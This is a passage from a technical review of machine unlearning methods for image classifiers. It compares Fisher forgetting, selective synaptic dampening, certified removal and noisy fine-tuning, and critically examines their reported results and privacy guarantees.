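Lack of pretraining is not enough to explain the collapse. Golatkar and colleagues pretrained their networks, whereas Foster and colleagues mention no pretraining for the ResNet-18. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that Fisher forgetting assumes the original and retrained models are already close. But because the noise is centred on the original weights, a large distance between the models lowers accuracy only if the operator adds more noise to cover it. Hsu and colleagues skipped pretraining, and their scrubbed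 ResNet-18 still reached 88.8% accuracy on test images.

Network size is a better explanation. Golatkar and colleagues halved the number of filters in each layer of their ResNet-18, which cuts the number of weights to about a quarter, and also removed the final residual block. Their noise makes every weight add the same amount to the expected loss, so the total increase grows with the number of weights. At variational forgetting's rate of 0.5 per million weights, the loss would rise by less than 1.4 for the reduced network but by 5.5 for the full one, which is more than the loss of 3.0 (ln 20) from guessing among 20 classes.

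Adding less noise can avoid such damage, but Foster and colleagues report neither the amount of Fisher noise they used nor any search for a good value. For dampening, they searched 50 settings on the rocket and vehicle classes, which are also the forget sets in three of the four comparisons. The table therefore compares a tuned method with Fisher forgetting at a single point on its trade-off between forgetting and accuracy.

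*DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same collapse. After Fisher forgetting, accuracy on the retained data was about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 9% for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST. A retrained network scored 99.9% on MNIST, so the cause was probably too much noise rather than a hard task. *DeepClean* also describes its baseline as including a Newton step, which Golatkar and colleagues had dropped because the diagonal Fisher was too crude for it. If the code actually took that step, it could have ruined the network without any noise.

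Less noise would have prevented the collapse, but the method might still have worked poorly. In the test by Hsu and colleagues, the network did not collapse, but scrubbing left it further from the retrained model than it had been before.

### Where dampening misses the retrained network

Dampening usually passes when the forget set is an entire class, because the retrained network recognises none of that class and any sufficiently thorough damage gives the same result. Subclasses are harder because a network trained without images of babies may still correctly label a baby as a person, and a good method should preserve that ability. The table gives the results for the other four subclasses that Foster and colleagues tested with the ResNet-18.

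| Subclass | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, dampened | Attack rate, retrained | Attack rate, dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 87.0% | 80.0% | 8.9% | 44.8% | 1.4% |
| Lamp | 72.7% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Mushroom | 72.2% | 10.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Sea | 96.3% | 91.5% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 21.8% |

Retraining lowers accuracy on babies by 7 points, and dampening lowers it by 78. The dampened network fails on babies far more often than a network trained without images of them, which is the Streisand effect. Foster and colleagues criticize two rival methods for this effect, which drove the attack rate for the sea images close to zero, but their own method does much the same for babies.

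The rule cannot target 80%. It shrinks the selected weights towards zero, but retraining might have given them any value. The Newton step and the kernel shift at least estimate the values that retraining would give.

With a vision transformer, dampening nearly matched retraining on babies: accuracy was 94.1%, against 93.2% for retraining, and the attack rate was 77.2%, against 77.4%. On lamps, the dampened model again forgot too much, with an accuracy of 14.6%, against 34.6% for retraining. On sea images it forgot too little, with an attack rate of 82.2%, against 66.0% for retraining.

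A single value of α doesn't suit every request. When the ResNet-18 was made to forget the CIFAR-100 class of babies, α = 10 cut its accuracy on the retained data from 76.4% to 44.1%. Raising α to 20 brought accuracy back to 73.0%, about the same as retraining. An operator who has discarded all the training data would need other labelled images to notice the drop in accuracy.

The attack can also miss knowledge that a simple accuracy test reveals, because it uses only the entropy of the outputs. After the vision transformer was supposed to have forgotten the class of electrical devices in CIFAR-20, it still recognised 53.5% of them, while a retrained model recognised none. Yet the attack rate was only 1.3%, below the retrained model's 9.8%. Foster and colleagues nevertheless define good forgetting as matching the retrained model's attack rate.

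The test on random images barely measures forgetting. Before any change, the ResNet-18 recognised 95.3% of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, with an attack rate of 75.8%. The retrained model's figures were 94.1% and 74.2%, so the unchanged model was already within two points of both. Dampening gave 93.6% and 72.7%, and lowered accuracy on the retained data by two points on average, though this varied widely between forget sets. On the vision transformer, dampening lowered the attack rate from 90.8% to 85.5%, further from the retrained model's 91.8%.

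### What is lost without noise

The information bound for Fisher forgetting divides by the noise variance. Selective synaptic dampening adds no noise, so the bound is infinite unless the dampened weights exactly equal the retrained ones.

Even with an infinite bound, the network may not leak everything, because the randomness of training may hide some of the difference. Nobody has calculated how much it hides. Foster and colleagues state that dampening gives no mathematical guarantee of forgetting, and that neither do the other methods they tested.

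Shrinking a weight is also reversible. A weight that goes from −0.5 to −0.04 keeps its sign, and anyone who knew the multiplier of 0.08 could divide by it to recover the original. An attacker normally wouldn't know the multipliers, but Gaussian noise would leave the old value uncertain even to someone who knew the whole procedure. Even a very small weight can reveal something about the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.001 that would have been exactly zero without that data.

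### Scores that vanish when the network fits its data

Foster and colleagues justify the Fisher score as a substitute for the second derivative of the loss. But their score is an empirical Fisher because it uses the true labels, so it shrinks almost to zero when a network fits its training data. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher approaches the real Fisher at a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has enough data for its size, and large networks rarely have that much data.

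The ratio of two tiny scores may not measure importance. In the earlier model with one weight and two labels, an image has an empirical score of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the image's true label. An image with p = 0.9 scores 0.01, and one with p = 0.999 scores 0.000001, so the first counts 10,000 times as much. With the real Fisher score, p(1 − p), it would count only about 90 times as much. The empirical score therefore depends mostly on the few images that the network hasn't quite fitted.

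The better a network has memorised the forget set, the smaller F_forget becomes, and the less likely any weight is to pass the threshold for dampening. A retained image with a wrong label that the network never learned would raise F_all for the weights it affects, protecting them from dampening.

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher may succeed in optimisation because it measures variation in gradients between examples rather than curvature. Something similar may explain why dampening often works, though nobody seems to have shown this. Weights whose gradients are unusually large on the forget set may be worth shrinking even if the scores measure curvature poorly.

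Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the score with one that needs no labels at all:

Ω_i = average over D of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂w_i|

‖f(x)‖² is the squared length of the network's output vector. The score measures how strongly the output responds to a weight, and the rest of the rule stays the same. Foster and colleagues wanted a method for operators who have the images that the network should forget, but not their labels. With this change, the score also doesn't automatically go to zero when the network fits its labels.

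The loss-free version came closer to retraining on the lamp images. When lamps were a CIFAR-20 subclass, the ResNet-18 recognised 7.3% of them after the loss-free version, 0.0% after the original version and 23.0% after retraining. The vision transformer recognised 24.1%, 14.6% and 34.6% respectively. When lamps were a full CIFAR-100 class, the transformer recognised 36.9% of them after the original version and none after the loss-free version.

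The results of selective synaptic dampening still depend on α. For the rocket class of CIFAR-100, every tested value from 5 to 25 removed the class and kept accuracy on the retained data between 74.7% and 76.1%. At α = 1 that accuracy fell to 16.9%, and at α = 50 the network still classified 71.9% of the rockets correctly.

### One trained network is not enough

Foster and colleagues reported no standard deviation for dampening on a fixed forget set, because dampening the same network always gives the same result. But the starting network depends on the training seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of that seed in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with 75 seeds on each dataset, and ran each forgetting method ten times on every network.

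If V_train is the variance due to the training seed and V_unlearn the variance between runs on the same network, then the average over I networks with J runs each has variance

(V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

More runs on one network reduce only the second term. For retained accuracy after using dampening to forget an entire class, V_train was 120 and V_unlearn 40, in squared percentage points, averaged over the classes tested. The average of ten runs on one network would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 4 points for one run on each of ten networks. Some classes were much more stable than others.

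By this calculation, estimating dampening's average retained accuracy with a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take around 500 trained networks, while the random-labels method would need only one. The drop to 44.1% on the baby class could therefore be typical of dampening or bad luck with one network, and its best results could likewise be typical or good luck.

V_unlearn should have been zero for a deterministic method. Lanyon and colleagues traced the nonzero value to an error in the published code, which averages the gradients in each batch before squaring them, while the formula squares each gradient first. Four images with gradients 1, −1, 1 and −1 should score 1, but as a batch they average to zero and score 0. The result therefore depends on which images share a batch, and this changes between runs because the program shuffles the images each time.

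Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code but kept α = 10. For subclasses, V_train for retained accuracy fell from 23 to 0.6. But for whole classes, V_train for forget-set accuracy rose from 0.1 to 455, a standard deviation of 21 points, so the network sometimes failed to forget. This is probably because α = 10 suited the faulty scores. Gradients from a mixed batch largely cancel, so the faulty code makes F_all too small. Those from a single-class batch probably cancel less, so the code exaggerates the ratio between the scores. Correct ratios are lower, and for a CIFAR-20 class they can't exceed 20, so fewer weights pass the threshold. Lanyon and colleagues say α needs retuning before anyone can judge the corrected method.

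With the same correction, the loss-free version was much steadier. For whole classes, V_train was 0.06 for retained accuracy and zero for forget-set accuracy. For subclasses, forget-set accuracy still had a standard deviation of about 7 points.

### Adding training or noise back

Shi and colleagues' DeepClean also selects weights by comparing empirical Fisher scores, but it divides by the score for the retained data. It sets the selected weights to zero, then trains only those weights on the retained data, for three epochs on CIFAR. Its threshold is much lower than in dampening, at 2 for a whole class and 1.1 for random images. At a threshold of 1, it selects about half of the network.

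A network that loses so many weights generally needs the extra training. Forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10 left a VGG-16 (another image network) with a retained accuracy of 16.5% after the reset and 95.6% after the extra training. The exception was forgetting a whole class of CIFAR-100, where retained accuracy was 99.9% after the reset alone. The extra training takes little time (71 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 284 for retraining), but the operator has to keep the retained data.

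Shi and colleagues also tested forgetting random images from CIFAR-100, which is a more informative test than forgetting random images from CIFAR-10 because retraining makes a large difference. A retrained ResNet-18 recognised 61.0% of the forget set, with an attack rate of 13.8%. These figures were 87.9% and 54.4% after DeepClean, and 99.9% and 91.3% after ordinary further training on the retained data. DeepClean removed about a third of the excess accuracy and half of the excess attack rate that remained after further training. Comparing Fisher scores seems to find the weights behind a class much more easily than those behind scattered examples, a limitation that Fisher forgetting shares.

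FINU, a method from 2026, returns to adding noise and needs only the trained network and the forget set. It uses Fisher scores to choose weights separately in each layer, then learns what noise to add to them to maximize the loss on the forget set. Tests covered forgetting classes, subclasses and individual samples, with datasets up to the size of ImageNet. An operator without the retained data could use FINU but not DeepClean.

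But maximizing the loss is the wrong goal whenever a retrained network would still classify the forgotten images correctly, as it does for 80% of the babies and 91.5% of the sea images in CIFAR-20. FINU also adds noise for a different reason than Fisher forgetting does. Its noise is meant to make the network fail on the forget set, which alone doesn't limit what an attacker could learn from the weights.

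## Certified removal: a Newton step with noise large enough for a proof

Selective synaptic dampening has no guarantee, and an operator can calculate the bound for Fisher forgetting only after retraining. In certified removal, the operator first proves an upper limit on the error of a scrubbing step, then adds enough noise to hide any error up to that limit. Guo and colleagues did this in 2020 for linear classifiers, whose output depends on a weighted sum of the input features. Extending the proof to deep networks has so far produced guarantees too weak to be meaningful.

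### The Newton step and the gradient it leaves

Guo and colleagues compare scrubbing with retraining itself. For every dataset, every example in it and every set R of possible weights, they require

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(scrubbed weights in R) / Pr(retrained weights in R) ≤ e^ε

A relaxed version adds the allowance δ, which makes it (ε,δ)-unlearning with retraining as the reference.

The training loss for n examples is

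L(w) = Σ ℓ(w · x_i, y_i) + (λn/2) ‖w‖²

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, and λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty. The penalty gives the loss a single minimum, w\*, and a curvature of at least λn in every direction.

Removing one example at w\* leaves the retained loss with gradient −g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss plus its share of the penalty, λw\*. The Newton step is the one derived for Fisher forgetting:

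w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹g

where H is the curvature matrix of the retained loss at w\*. The logistic loss isn't quadratic, so the step misses the new minimum slightly and leaves a gradient r. Guo and colleagues bound r in three steps, assuming that every feature vector has length at most 1 and every example's gradient has length at most C:

1. The length of g is at most 2C, because the penalty's share λw\* is no longer than C at the minimum.
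2. The retained loss has a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the step s = H⁻¹g is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)).
3. The step would be exact if the curvature stayed constant along it. If the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ, the length of r is at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖².

Together these give

‖r‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Doubling the dataset halves the bound, and doubling the penalty quarters it.

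### Hiding the gradient

A small r can still identify the deleted example, as the weight of 0.001 in Guo and colleagues' earlier example does. To hide it, they add a random linear term to the loss before training:

L_b(w) = L(w) + b · w, with b drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The operator keeps b secret. After the Newton step, the gradient of the retained loss plus b equals r instead of zero. But that makes w⁻ the exact minimum of the retained loss with a slightly different random term, b − r. If b is 3.0 and r is 0.1 in some direction, the scrubbed weights are the ones that retraining would have produced with a random term of 2.9. An observer who wants to detect the deletion has to tell b from b − r, and the Gaussian mechanism limits how well anyone can do that:

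σ = r_max √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε

where r_max is the bound on the length of r.

The random term shifts the trained weights by about H⁻¹b, so they move least in the directions where the loss curves most, as in Fisher forgetting. This shift lowers accuracy as soon as the model is trained, before anyone has asked for a deletion.

### How removals use up the allowance

Leftover gradients from successive removals add up. The operator keeps a running total of the bounds on their size and retrains with a new b once the total exceeds σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)). Allowing twice as many removals before retraining requires twice the noise or twice the ε. Removing m examples in a single step adds more to the total than removing them one by one, because the bound for a batch grows with m².

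The general bound is too pessimistic to be useful here. Take the task of telling 3s from 8s in MNIST, with about 12,000 training images, λ = 0.001 and σ = 10. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the allowance is about 2.3. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = ¼, so the bound for one removal is about 83, and the operator would have to retrain at the first request. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the actual data:

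‖r‖ ≤ γ ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

where X is the matrix of retained examples. It was orders of magnitude smaller than the general bound in their MNIST experiments, and the true leftover gradient was smaller still. The images that needed the largest updates were oddly written digits.

Certified removal was also tested on linear classifiers trained on features from large networks that had learned from public data. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the method allowed more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1, with accuracy falling from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

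If the feature network is also trained on data that people may withdraw, Guo and colleagues train it with differential privacy and add its ε to the linear layer's. The number of removals allowed then depends mainly on the feature network, because its ε grows with each additional example the guarantee must cover.

### Why the proof fails for deep networks

Every step above uses convexity. With a single minimum, each b corresponds to exactly one weight vector, so a small leftover gradient means that the scrubbed weights are close to the retrained ones. A deep network's loss has many minima. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, so scrubbing might leave w at 1 when retraining would have ended at −1. The leftover gradient is zero at both points, even though the two networks are easy to tell apart by their weights.

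Negative curvature causes a different failure, in which the Newton step moves uphill. At w = 0.2, the same loss slopes down towards the minimum at 1, with gradient −0.768 and curvature −3.52. A Newton step moves w to 0.2 − 0.768/3.52 ≈ −0.02, close to the peak between the two minima.

The operator also needs values for the constants in the formula. For logistic regression, C and γ are known, and the penalty guarantees a minimum curvature. Nobody knows the corresponding constants for a deep network. In networks with ReLU units, the gradient jumps, so strictly speaking no finite constant exists.

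### Making the curvature positive

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, address the first two problems with two changes. They add a constant κ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the Newton step

w⁻ = w\* − (H + κI)⁻¹ ∇L_r(w\*)

and they train all networks under the constraint that the weight vector has length at most C. The constraint barely affected accuracy. For an All-CNN on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.0% with it and 83.2% without.

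If κ exceeds the largest absolute curvature, the step always goes downhill. In the example above, κ = 5 makes the curvature 1.48 and moves w from 0.2 to 0.72. But a larger κ shortens the step, and κ = 200 moves w only to 0.204.

Let M be the fastest rate at which the curvature can change and h_min the smallest curvature at w\*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the retrained weights w′ satisfies

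‖w⁻ − w′‖ ≤ 2C (MC + κ) / (κ + h_min)

They then add Gaussian noise to every weight according to the classical formula, with this bound as Δ.

The limit on length alone already gives a bound of 2C without the Newton step. The Newton step gives a smaller bound only if h_min exceeds MC, which is impossible where the loss has negative curvature. With the values that Zhang and colleagues used for the All-CNN (C = 20, M = 1, h_min = 0 and κ = 200), the bound is 44 with the Newton step and 40 without it.

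Their actual algorithm estimates the inverse curvature from 1,000 samples, which is much faster (470 times for a small network) but adds an error that makes the bound larger. The original version of the paper made the term for this error too small, and a later version corrects it. With the same assumed constants, the corrected bound for a network of this size is above 2,000.

### The experiments on deep networks

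Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 random training images from each of three networks: a three-layer network on MNIST, an All-CNN on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives averages over three seeds, with relearn time in epochs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy, original | 98.3% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| Forget-set accuracy, retrained | 97.2% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
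| Forget-set accuracy, scrubbed | 97.6% | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Test accuracy, original | 97.5% | 83.0% | 93.3% |
| Test accuracy, retrained | 97.2% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| Test accuracy, scrubbed | 97.4% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| Relearn time, retrained | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Relearn time, scrubbed | 24 | 25 | 9 |
| Attack accuracy, retrained | 93.1% | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Attack accuracy, scrubbed | 93.2% | 78.0% | 88.6% |

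The method ran more than ten times as fast as retraining and lowered test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it removes information more effectively than the other approximate methods they tested. The results on CIFAR-10, where retraining makes the most difference, give little support for this. Retraining lowered accuracy on the forget set by 5.3 points, while scrubbing lowered it by only 0.1. The scrubbed network also took longer to relearn the forget set than a network that had never seen it, which forgetting alone can't explain. The retrained network did no better against the membership inference attack, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the attack.

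The comparison with Fisher forgetting is also uninformative. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher-scrubbed network's three average accuracies equal the original's to two decimal places, so the noise was probably too small to have any effect. Foster and colleagues apparently used too much noise.

A test with different values of κ explains the small effect. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 10,000 lowered the uncorrected error bound from 390 to 44, but the measured distance between the scrubbed and retrained weights stayed at 26.2. At κ = 10,000 the Newton step is close to zero, so 26.2 is essentially the distance between the original and retrained networks, and the larger steps at lower κ did not reduce it. Two weight vectors no longer than 20 can be that far apart only if the angle between them is more than 80 degrees. Retraining without 2% of the images therefore produced very different weights, which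 fits the instability that Kwok and colleagues found in training from random weights.

### The guarantee in numbers

Zhang and colleagues first chose noise small enough to preserve accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for the All-CNN, and then calculated the guarantee. They report ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1. Even ε = 100 allows one probability to be 10⁴³ times the other, and any procedure satisfies the condition when δ = 1.

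The reported ε values are also too low for the stated noise. With a bound of 44 and δ = 0.1, the classical formula gives ε of about 99,000, but that formula is valid only for ε below 1. For larger ε, Balle and Wang prove that σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε) when δ is below about ½, which puts ε at 970 million or more.

These figures rest on assumed constants. Zhang and colleagues set M to 1, h_min to 0 and the largest curvature, L, to 1, and acknowledge that the calculated guarantee can therefore be imprecise. They measured a curvature of about 12 in the MNIST network, so their value of L is too low. For that network they used κ = 1, although the theorem requires κ to exceed the largest curvature. They argue that a smaller κ only makes the bound larger, but this holds only if no direction has a curvature below −1.

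The bound doesn't grow with repeated requests because it already assumes the greatest possible distance. In a test with ten requests of 1,000 SVHN images each, the network stayed accurate. However, if the guarantee for each request covers only that request's images, the total ε after k requests is kε.

Basaran and colleagues, whose method replaces the missing training data with a substitute dataset, also set the unknown constants to 1. They use ε = 5,000 and δ = 1, and any algorithm meets the certificate's condition when δ = 1.

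### Later work on convex losses

Most progress in 2025 and 2026 has still been on convex losses, where researchers have found several ways to add less noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses the fact that the retained data don't need protection from the deletion. The usual calculation sets the noise for the worst possible dataset, whose curvature may come only from the penalty λ. The operator can instead use the curvature λ_R of the actual retained data, which multiplies the noise for a Newton step by (λ/λ_R)³. If λ_R is twice λ, an eighth of the noise is enough. In experiments where this smaller noise preserved accuracy, the worst-case noise made the predictions nearly random.

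Noise can also depend on which example is removed, as in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026). That paper's full proof for training with noise covers only ridge regression (a linear model with squared error and an L2 penalty), which it applies to features from a frozen network. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) instead shapes the noise to the curvature matrix, much as Fisher forgetting does, but with a proof. Its version of Newton's method converges even when the original and retrained weights are far apart. This removes one of the obstacles described above, but only for convex losses such as regularised logistic regression.

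Zou et al. (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, find that when a convex model has about as many weights as training examples, one Newton step is not enough even for a single deletion, but two are. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) finds that one step with Gaussian noise is enough under a different standard, based on how well a statistical test could distinguish the updated model from one retrained without the deleted data. The results differ because the papers define the guarantee differently, not because they use a different Newton step.

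*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes operators who may store a hidden, noise-free copy of the weights from those who must discard it. This matters over a long series of deletions because, without the hidden copy, the noise from one deletion enters the starting point of the next. More precise optimisation at each deletion then allows smaller noise.

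The obstacle remains for deep networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, calls non-convexity a key barrier, and *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* names the non-linear course of training as the main difficulty. One alternative, which the next section covers, drops the smoothness assumptions and relies on noisy fine-tuning.

### Certificates and information bounds on one scale

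With Gaussian noise, an operator can convert a pair (ε,δ) into nats. Balle and Wang restate a known result for two weight vectors a distance D apart, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities, at the weights an attacker sees, has a normal distribution with mean D²/(2σ²) and variance D²/σ². The mean is the KL divergence, the same quantity that Golatkar and colleagues report for Fisher forgetting.

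For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact condition requires σ of about 3.73 times the largest difference Δ (the classical formula gives 4.84). The divergence is then at most 1/(2 × 3.73²), or 0.036 nats. The table converts the other figures in the same way, treating the noise on both networks as equal. The last column gives the smallest ε for δ = 0.00001.

| | Distance in noise standard deviations | Nats | ε |
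|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with ε = 1 | 0.27 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Fisher forgetting, 100 Lacuna-10 photographs | 81 | 3,300 | 3,600 |
| Fisher forgetting, CIFAR-10 class | 957 | 458,100 | 462,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, measured distance | 26,200 | 342 million | 342 million |

At 0.036 nats, an attacker who knows both possible centres can correctly guess which one the noise was added to at most 55% of the time. Reducing 3,300 nats to 0.036 would take noise with about 300 times the standard deviation, and in the quadratic approximation the loss would rise 92,000 times as much.

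The last row has the highest value, even though its method comes with a certificate. In the Fisher experiments, pretraining kept the weights close together, and the noise was large enough to damage accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the weights were far apart and there was almost no noise. Hiding the measured distance of 26.2 at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 98 on every weight, in a network whose weight vector has length at most 20.

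The certificate in the first row, with ε = 1, holds for every dataset and every forget set of the permitted size. The Fisher figures in the other rows describe particular forget sets, and the theorem behind them concerns an average over training seeds. If one seed in 10,000 left 360 nats and all the others left none, the average would be only 0.036 nats, but that one seed would reveal the forget set's presence almost with certainty. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is ten times what δ = 0.00001 allows.

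The values in the last three rows can also be far too high, because they don't account for how much the randomness of training hides from an attacker who doesn't know the seed. A certificate could use that randomness only if someone proved how much it hides, and nobody has done that for deep networks.

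## Noisy fine-tuning: spreading the noise over many training steps

Certified removal adds noise once, and in a deep network the noise needed for a meaningful guarantee would ruin the model. Noisy fine-tuning adds a smaller amount of noise at every step of further training on the retained data. In 2025, Koloskova and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure that assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, so it covers deep networks. But the proof requires so much noise that the network loses most of what it originally learned, including what it learned from the retained data.

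### Earlier methods and their assumptions

In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise after each gradient step, starting with the original training. If the weights leave a ball of fixed radius, the method moves them back into it. Over time, the weights settle into a single probability distribution that depends only on the data, even if the loss has many minima. To forget an example, the operator replaces it in the dataset and continues the noisy training. The remaining privacy loss falls exponentially with the number of steps.

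The proof requires a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, which excludes networks with ReLU units. The rate of forgetting also depends on a constant that nobody can usefully bound for a deep network. For non-convex losses, the bound contains the factor exp(4R²/s²), where R is the radius of the ball and s is the standard deviation of the noise per step. With R = 1 and s = 0.25, that factor is about 6 × 10²⁷. Chien and colleagues say that the non-convex bound is too loose to use in practice, and they tested only logistic regression. In those tests, removing 100 examples at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining.

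*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, extends the idea to training in small batches. The method reached similar accuracy to earlier methods with 2% of their gradient computations, or 10% without small batches. The proof assumes a convex loss.

*Rewind-to-Delete* drops both convexity and noisy training. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, train normally for T steps, save a checkpoint K steps before the end, and add noise to the finished weights. When a request arrives, they return to the checkpoint, train for K steps on the retained data and add noise again. For a forget set of m examples out of n, with m much smaller than n, the noise needed is approximately

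σ = (2mG / Lnε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · [ (1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K ]

where η is the step size, G the largest possible gradient and L the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The bracket grows exponentially with the length of training because, in the worst case, each step multiplies the distance between two networks by 1 + ηL. With ηL = 0.1 and 100 training steps, going back 90 steps still requires 61% of the noise needed without going back at all. Going back all 100 steps needs no noise, but that is retraining.

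In one experiment, Mu and Klabjan used a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of celebrities as male or female, and removed all the photographs of a few people (the forget set). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After they repeated 74% of the training and added noise of 0.01 per weight, the AUC on the forget set fell from 0.999 to 0.900, compared with 0.946 after retraining. On test data it fell from 0.984 to 0.953, while retraining left it at 0.984. The network therefore did worse on the forgotten people than a retrained one, and the drop on test data suggests that some of this was general damage. The comparison used a fixed noise level for all the certified methods instead of calculating it from the formula.

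### The procedure

Koloskova and colleagues replace these assumptions with clipping. To clip a vector to length C means to shorten it to length C if it is longer, without changing its direction. The procedure has three stages:

1. Clip the vector of trained weights to length C₀.
2. For T steps, compute the gradient g on a batch of retained data, clip it to length C₁, and update the weights by w → w − γ(clipped g + λw) + n.
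3. Fine-tune on the retained data without noise.

Here γ is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and n is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. The last stage uses only the noisy weights and the retained data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee, by the data-processing inequality.

The guarantee is defined relative to the same procedure applied to a retrained model. The proof therefore has to show that runs starting from the original weights and from the retrained weights end in nearly the same distribution.

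### Privacy amplification by iteration

After the first clipping, the two runs are at most 2C₀ apart. They then train on the same data with the same amount of noise, and an attacker sees only the final weights. Each further noisy step makes it harder to infer where a run started, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration.

Suppose that the training steps leave the gap Z between the runs unchanged. Noise added once leaves Z²/(2σ²) nats. With T steps, the proof closes the gap a little at a time:

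1. Divide the gap into T equal parts of length Z/T.
2. At each step, replace the noise in the second run with noise whose centre is Z/T closer to the first run. An observer can hardly notice such a small shift, which costs (Z/T)²/(2σ²) nats.
3. After T steps the runs coincide, and the total cost is T · (Z/T)²/(2σ²) = Z²/(2Tσ²).

Thirty steps therefore leave a thirtieth of the information that a single step with the same noise would leave. Independent noise added over 30 steps totals √30 times the noise of one step, and adding that total all at once would give the same guarantee, so any advantage of spreading the noise out has to come from the training between steps where noise is added.

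The proof uses the Rényi divergence to get a guarantee in terms of ε and δ. This is a variant of the KL divergence that gives more weight to rare outcomes as its order q increases. For two equally wide Gaussians, it is q times the KL divergence. The operator adds ln(1/δ)/(q − 1) to the divergence to get ε, and chooses the q that gives the lowest ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best q is about 24.5, and the standard deviation of the noise must be 4.9 times the distance it has to hide. The classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives almost the same factor, 4.84.

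### Why clipping can replace convexity

With a convex, smooth loss and a small enough step size, gradient steps never move two runs further apart. If the loss is strongly convex, each step multiplies the distance between the runs by some factor c below 1, so after T steps the divergence between them is at most c^(2T) · Z²/(2σ²) nats. The proof for noisy stochastic gradient descent relies on this.

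On a deep network's loss, training can move the runs further apart. On the earlier example, (w² − 1)², two runs that start at −0.1 and 0.1 move to about −0.14 and 0.14 after one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, then continue towards different minima.

Clipping limits how fast this can happen. No gradient step is longer than γC₁, so a step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁, whatever the loss looks like. Without weight decay, the noise therefore has to cover a total gap of 2C₀ + 2γC₁T, and the condition for ε = 1 is

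σ ≥ 4.9 · (2C₀ + 2γC₁T) / √T

Adding steps reduces the required noise only up to T = C₀/(γC₁), where the required noise is 19.6 · √(γC₀C₁). Beyond that point, the gap that the gradients might create grows faster than the protection from extra steps.

Weight decay reduces the noise much further. It multiplies both weight vectors, and so the gap between them, by ρ = 1 − γλ at every step. It also shrinks the noise from earlier steps. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, corrected an indexing mistake in the original proof. Their version leads to the condition

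σ · √(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2T−2)) ≥ 4.9 · [ 2C₀ρ^T + 2γC₁ (1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ) ]

The left side is the standard deviation of the total noise in each weight at the end of the noisy phase. The bracket on the right is the largest possible gap between the two runs at that point.

Koloskova and colleagues also analysed model clipping, which clips the weights to a length C₂ at every step and leaves the gradients alone. The gap is then never more than 2C₂ before the noise, regardless of what the gradients did. A general property of noisy steps on a bounded region gives a guarantee with δ = θ^T, where

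θ = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r), with r = 2C₂/σ

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The formula for θ is Balle and Wang's exact δ for a single dose of Gaussian noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a single step needs noise of 7.5 · C₂, but with 30 steps each one needs only 0.78 · C₂.

### How much noise the formulas require

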